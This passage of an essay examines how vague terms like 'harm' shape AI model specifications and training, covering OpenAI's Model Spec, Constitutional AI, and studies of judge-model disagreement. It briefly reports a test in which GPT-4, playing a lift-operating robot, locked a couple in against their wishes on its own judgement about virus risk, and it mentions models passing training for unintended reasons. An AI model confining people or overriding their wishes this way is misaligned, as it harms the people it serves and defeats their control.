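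In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), one of these documents, the company lists preventing its models from causing "serious harm" among its goals. OpenAI revises the text often. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, the edition of 29 October 2026 arranges the guidance around five values, including harm minimization, and clarifies how a model should exercise judgement in unfamiliar situations.

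OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two aids for "gray areas". Decision rubrics list considerations to weigh, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". For example, a model acting on a user's behalf should prefer reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, but also finish the task quickly and well. The other aid is worked examples, many close to a boundary, that usually pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the acceptable reply supplies the plan and the unacceptable one starts with ethical questions.

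Each example rules out every way of making a moral term precise that would misclassify the example, but leaves the other ways open. OpenAI wants one reader to be able to tell whether another's reply follows the rules, but it accepts that there will be some "judgment calls at the margins". The opening statement of goals should help where the wording is unclear, but its term "serious harm" also has borderline cases.

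### What training does with a borderline case

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed a training method called Constitutional AI. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, the method has these steps:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful and collect its replies to requests that may be harmful.
2. A copy of the model criticises each reply in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the reply. They repeat this several times, with a new principle each time.
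3. The developers train a new model on the revised replies, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of replies, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
5. Further training makes the new model more likely to write the kind of reply that the judge picks.

Suppose the principle is "minimize harm", and a reply bluntly tells a user that her novel isn't good enough to publish. He et al. point out that a model may read "harm" narrowly, as physical harm only, or broadly, to include emotional harm, and may switch unpredictably between the two. The blunt reply is harmless on the narrow reading but may be a borderline case on the broad one, because hurt feelings range from brief disappointment to real distress. But the judge in step 4 has to pick one of the two replies, and the record of its choice doesn't show whether the case was borderline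 or clear.

Many choices together do leave some trace of the difficulty. Developers commonly turn choices into scores by assuming that a judge's chance of picking reply A over reply B depends on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If judges prefer a gentler reply to a blunt one in 99 comparisons out of 100, the gentler one scores about 4.6 higher. If they prefer it in only 60, it scores about 0.4 higher. The same 0.4 gap could arise in two ways. Six judges in ten may firmly count hurt feelings as harm while the other four firmly don't, or all of them may understand "harm" in the same way, find the replies almost equally harmful, and lean slightly towards the gentler one.

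Averaging verdicts also discards information about which ones go together. Suppose two panels of four judges assess whether replies are harmful. On each panel, two judges count hurt feelings as harm and two count damaged reputations as harm. On Panel A, the same two judges count both, and the other two count neither. On Panel B, two judges count only hurt feelings, and the other two count only damaged reputations.

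| Reply | Share of Panel A that finds harm | Share of Panel B that finds harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hurts the user's feelings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Damages someone's reputation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does both | 1/2 | 1 |

The averages for the first two replies don't show which panel produced them, so they aren't enough to predict the verdict on the third, but a record of each judge's verdicts would be. Williams's model keeps the same kind of information by giving each sharpening its own utility function.

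Once a developer has a scoring model, every reply gets an exact number. As far as the scores go, the developer seems to have replaced a vague objective with an exact one under the same name. But nobody chose this exact objective or could write it down, and a different judge model, or a different random choice of principles, might have produced another. The scoring model's boundary is a little like the hidden one that epistemicists believe vague terms have, except that an engineer can find it by running replies through the model.

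But the written objective is still vague, and developers use it to correct the scores. When training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as "a serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the document. So the scores have much the same role as Darryl's 30-second limit.

Written instructions don't settle what a trained model aims at, if it aims at anything. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It also warns that a model can produce the right replies in training for unintended reasons. The model's aim could therefore be vague despite exact scores, or exact despite a vague document.

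### How often judges disagree

He et al. tested how consistently models apply written principles. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, the list of principles for Claude, and had five openly available models judge whether replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half the conversations. For two rules, they were not unanimous in more than 85 per cent. One of these required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

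Two judges could disagree about whether a reply recognises a right to equality without finding anything borderline about "equality", so these figures don't measure vagueness. If a user wants a soup recipe, for example, a judge first has to decide whether the rule applies to soup recipes at all, and Constitutional AI has no step for checking this.

The experiments on rewording point the same way. One of the original rules required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The best revision required only that they "not promote or condone" them. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which for yes-or-no verdicts runs from 0, when all the judges agree, to 1, when they split evenly:

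*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of judges who say the reply complies. A panel of five that splits four to one has an entropy of about 0.72, and one that splits three to two has about 0.97. In the rewording tests, one model stood in for twelve judges, each with a different instruction for interpreting rules. The revision reduced average entropy on 5,000 new conversations from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but it is hard to say whether it opposes torture. "Cruelty" is as vague in the new rule as it was in the old one.

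Another revision replaced "minimize overall threats to humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033, even though the revision added the word "harm". The judges probably hadn't been disagreeing mainly about where vague words stop applying.

Rewording can also change what a rule requires. If a user boasts about mistreating his dog, a reply that ignores the remark arguably satisfies the revised rule about cruelty but breaks the original. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions found no substantial change of meaning in the ones that He and colleagues selected. But He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

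They also tried keeping the rules unchanged and telling the five judges how to interpret them. This reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, though some instructions worked for one rule and not for another. Without these instructions, all five judges tended to read the rules broadly, but most of them gave a narrow reading to a rule about avoiding "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". A developer who writes "harm" and leaves its interpretation to a judge model may therefore get a broad reading in one rule and a narrow one in another.

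### Conflicts between rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases in which a document's principles conflict. They used models to write more than 410,000 requests, each setting two values against each other. In one, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models replied to each request. Zhang and colleagues scored every reply from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and used the spread of these scores to measure how much the models disagreed.

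Three judge models then checked replies from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. By majority vote of the judges, all five models fell short on 9.7 per cent of the requests that divided the models most and on 0.7 per cent of those that divided them least. If one judge's objection is enough to count a reply as falling short, the first figure rises to 49.4 per cent, so the apparent failure rate depends heavily on how the verdicts are combined.

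On average, two judges agreed on about 72 per cent of the replies. Judges objected to about 40 per cent of replies overall, so two judges objecting at random at that rate would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of them. The actual agreement was therefore (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 42 per cent, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues report the same value, 0.42, for Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, and call it moderate.

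Many of the failures are conflicts between principles, as expected from how Zhang and colleagues built the requests. For example, a request may be risky but also have a legitimate use in research. Refusing it breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering it breaks a safety principle. The two principles could conflict even if both were exact.

Other disagreements concern what a principle means. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the model's reply because it contained no scientific falsehoods, and another objected that omitting established theories made it inaccurate. The reply may be a borderline case of "accurate", or the two judges may each be applying a clear but different standard.

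The judges could have helped to separate these possibilities, because they could answer "ambiguous" as well as "compliant" or "non-compliant". But Zhang and colleagues counted "ambiguous" together with "non-compliant", so we can't tell from their totals how often a judge found a case unclear. A more direct test, which neither study ran, would use a series like Darryl's, in which each reply is slightly blunter than the one before, and let the judges call any reply unclear. The result would look like disagreement if each judge drew a confident line in a different place, and much more like vagueness if they all hesitated over roughly the same replies.

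The models in the study are also old now. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that the company has since removed two of the five, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, from ChatGPT and has revised the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better with the Spec, though it attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by newer rules.

### Reasons to leave a standard vague

Lawmakers have long had to choose between exact rules and vague standards. He et al. give two reasons for choosing vague standards. Vagueness can help a law pass, because legislators who disagree can each hope for the reading they prefer, and it lets the law adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw.

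*Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* (Silk, 2019) discusses a related reason for vague wording, from the philosopher Scott Soames. He thinks it lets lawmakers leave hard cases to people who will know more when those cases arise. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park without considering skateboards, and a judge later has to decide whether a skateboard is a vehicle. She can allow skateboards if the city wanted to reduce pollution, or keep them out if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths.

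This reason applies only partly to AI systems. A judge can hear evidence about skateboards and crowded paths, but OpenAI observes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", and treats this as a reason to write more specific rules. Leaving the judgement to a model makes more sense when the request contains the relevant facts, as it may when the model decides how bluntly to criticise a novel, than when the answer depends on who is asking and why, as it might with a question about a dangerous drug.

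Vagueness also makes decisions harder to predict. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott worries that in borderline cases the law doesn't constrain the judge, so government becomes somewhat arbitrary and people can't use the law to guide their conduct. He and colleagues give an example in which the model GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift. Its instructions included Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After being told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it shut in a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. Later it released them, on the ground that keeping them there might do more harm than good. No particular minute in the lift looks like the first harmful one, and the couple could hardly have predicted the robot's decisions from Asimov's law.

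Courts in the United States can limit the problem by following earlier rulings, reviewing how lower courts interpret the law, and striking down laws that are too vague to guide anyone. Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards. When a judge model prefers one reply to another, its choice affects the next model but doesn't create a precedent that a later judge has to follow.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law, and the document's worked examples work somewhat like precedents. But the company deliberately keeps them few and chooses which hard cases they cover. It also thinks "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable and act more independently, which suggests the present balance between vague standards and exact rules won't suit every later system.

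### Whether developers need a theory of vagueness

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to apply theories of vagueness to the design of AI systems. They match three theories to three approaches:

| Theory of vagueness | View of values | What developers rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | There is a right answer that better information may reveal | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
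| Worldly | Values are plural, and no single scheme can rank them | People's refusal of systems that don't suit them |
| Semantic | Communities draw the lines in different places | Measures of whether outcomes are equitable |

Dobbe and colleagues think that none of these is enough by itself, and that mathematics can't settle what counts as "safe". They want developers to consult the people a system affects at every stage, from setting its goal to running it, and to treat dissent as a sign that the goal may need to change.

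The advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend much on the theories. Williamson thinks nobody can know where the boundary of a vague word lies, so his epistemicism gives no reason to expect that more data about people's choices will reveal the boundary of "safe". Dobbe and colleagues also use "vagueness" for almost any lack of an agreed standard, including conflicts between groups with different values, which could continue even if every word were exact.

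Later tests of written principles focus more on wording. Zhang and colleagues use disagreement among models to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples, while He and colleagues try to reduce disagreement by rewriting rules or constraining judges. This is useful when the wording caused the disagreement, but when people have different values, a rewritten rule can make the judges agree without reducing the disagreement among people.

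Silk doubts that theories of vagueness settle much about the law. Soames had argued that epistemicism can't explain the benefits of delegation, because if "vehicle" already has an exact boundary, a judge applying a ban on vehicles must first decide which side skateboards probably fall on, whatever the ban's purpose. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may be one of the facts about usage that fix the boundary, in which case evidence about the purpose is also evidence about the boundary.

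More generally, Silk argues that a theory of what vague words mean doesn't imply a theory of what judges should do. For example, an epistemicist can hold that judges may decide a borderline case either way. Someone who thinks ordinary usage leaves several boundaries open can hold that judges must act as if the law had fixed one of them.

Developers training a model have to decide whether to reward a borderline reply, penalise it or leave it out of the data, whether or not "harmful" has a hidden boundary. The existence of a boundary matters more for what an average score means. Suppose three judges out of five call a reply harmful. If there is a hidden boundary, 0.6 might be an estimate of the chance that the reply crosses it, though a poor one if the judges can't detect the boundary. If nothing settles whether the reply is harmful, 0.6 is only a record of how they voted. In that case, a developer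 can still use the average as a policy for hard cases, but she has to defend the policy by its results, such as fewer distressed users or fewer pointless refusals, and not by claiming that the average shows which replies are really harmful.
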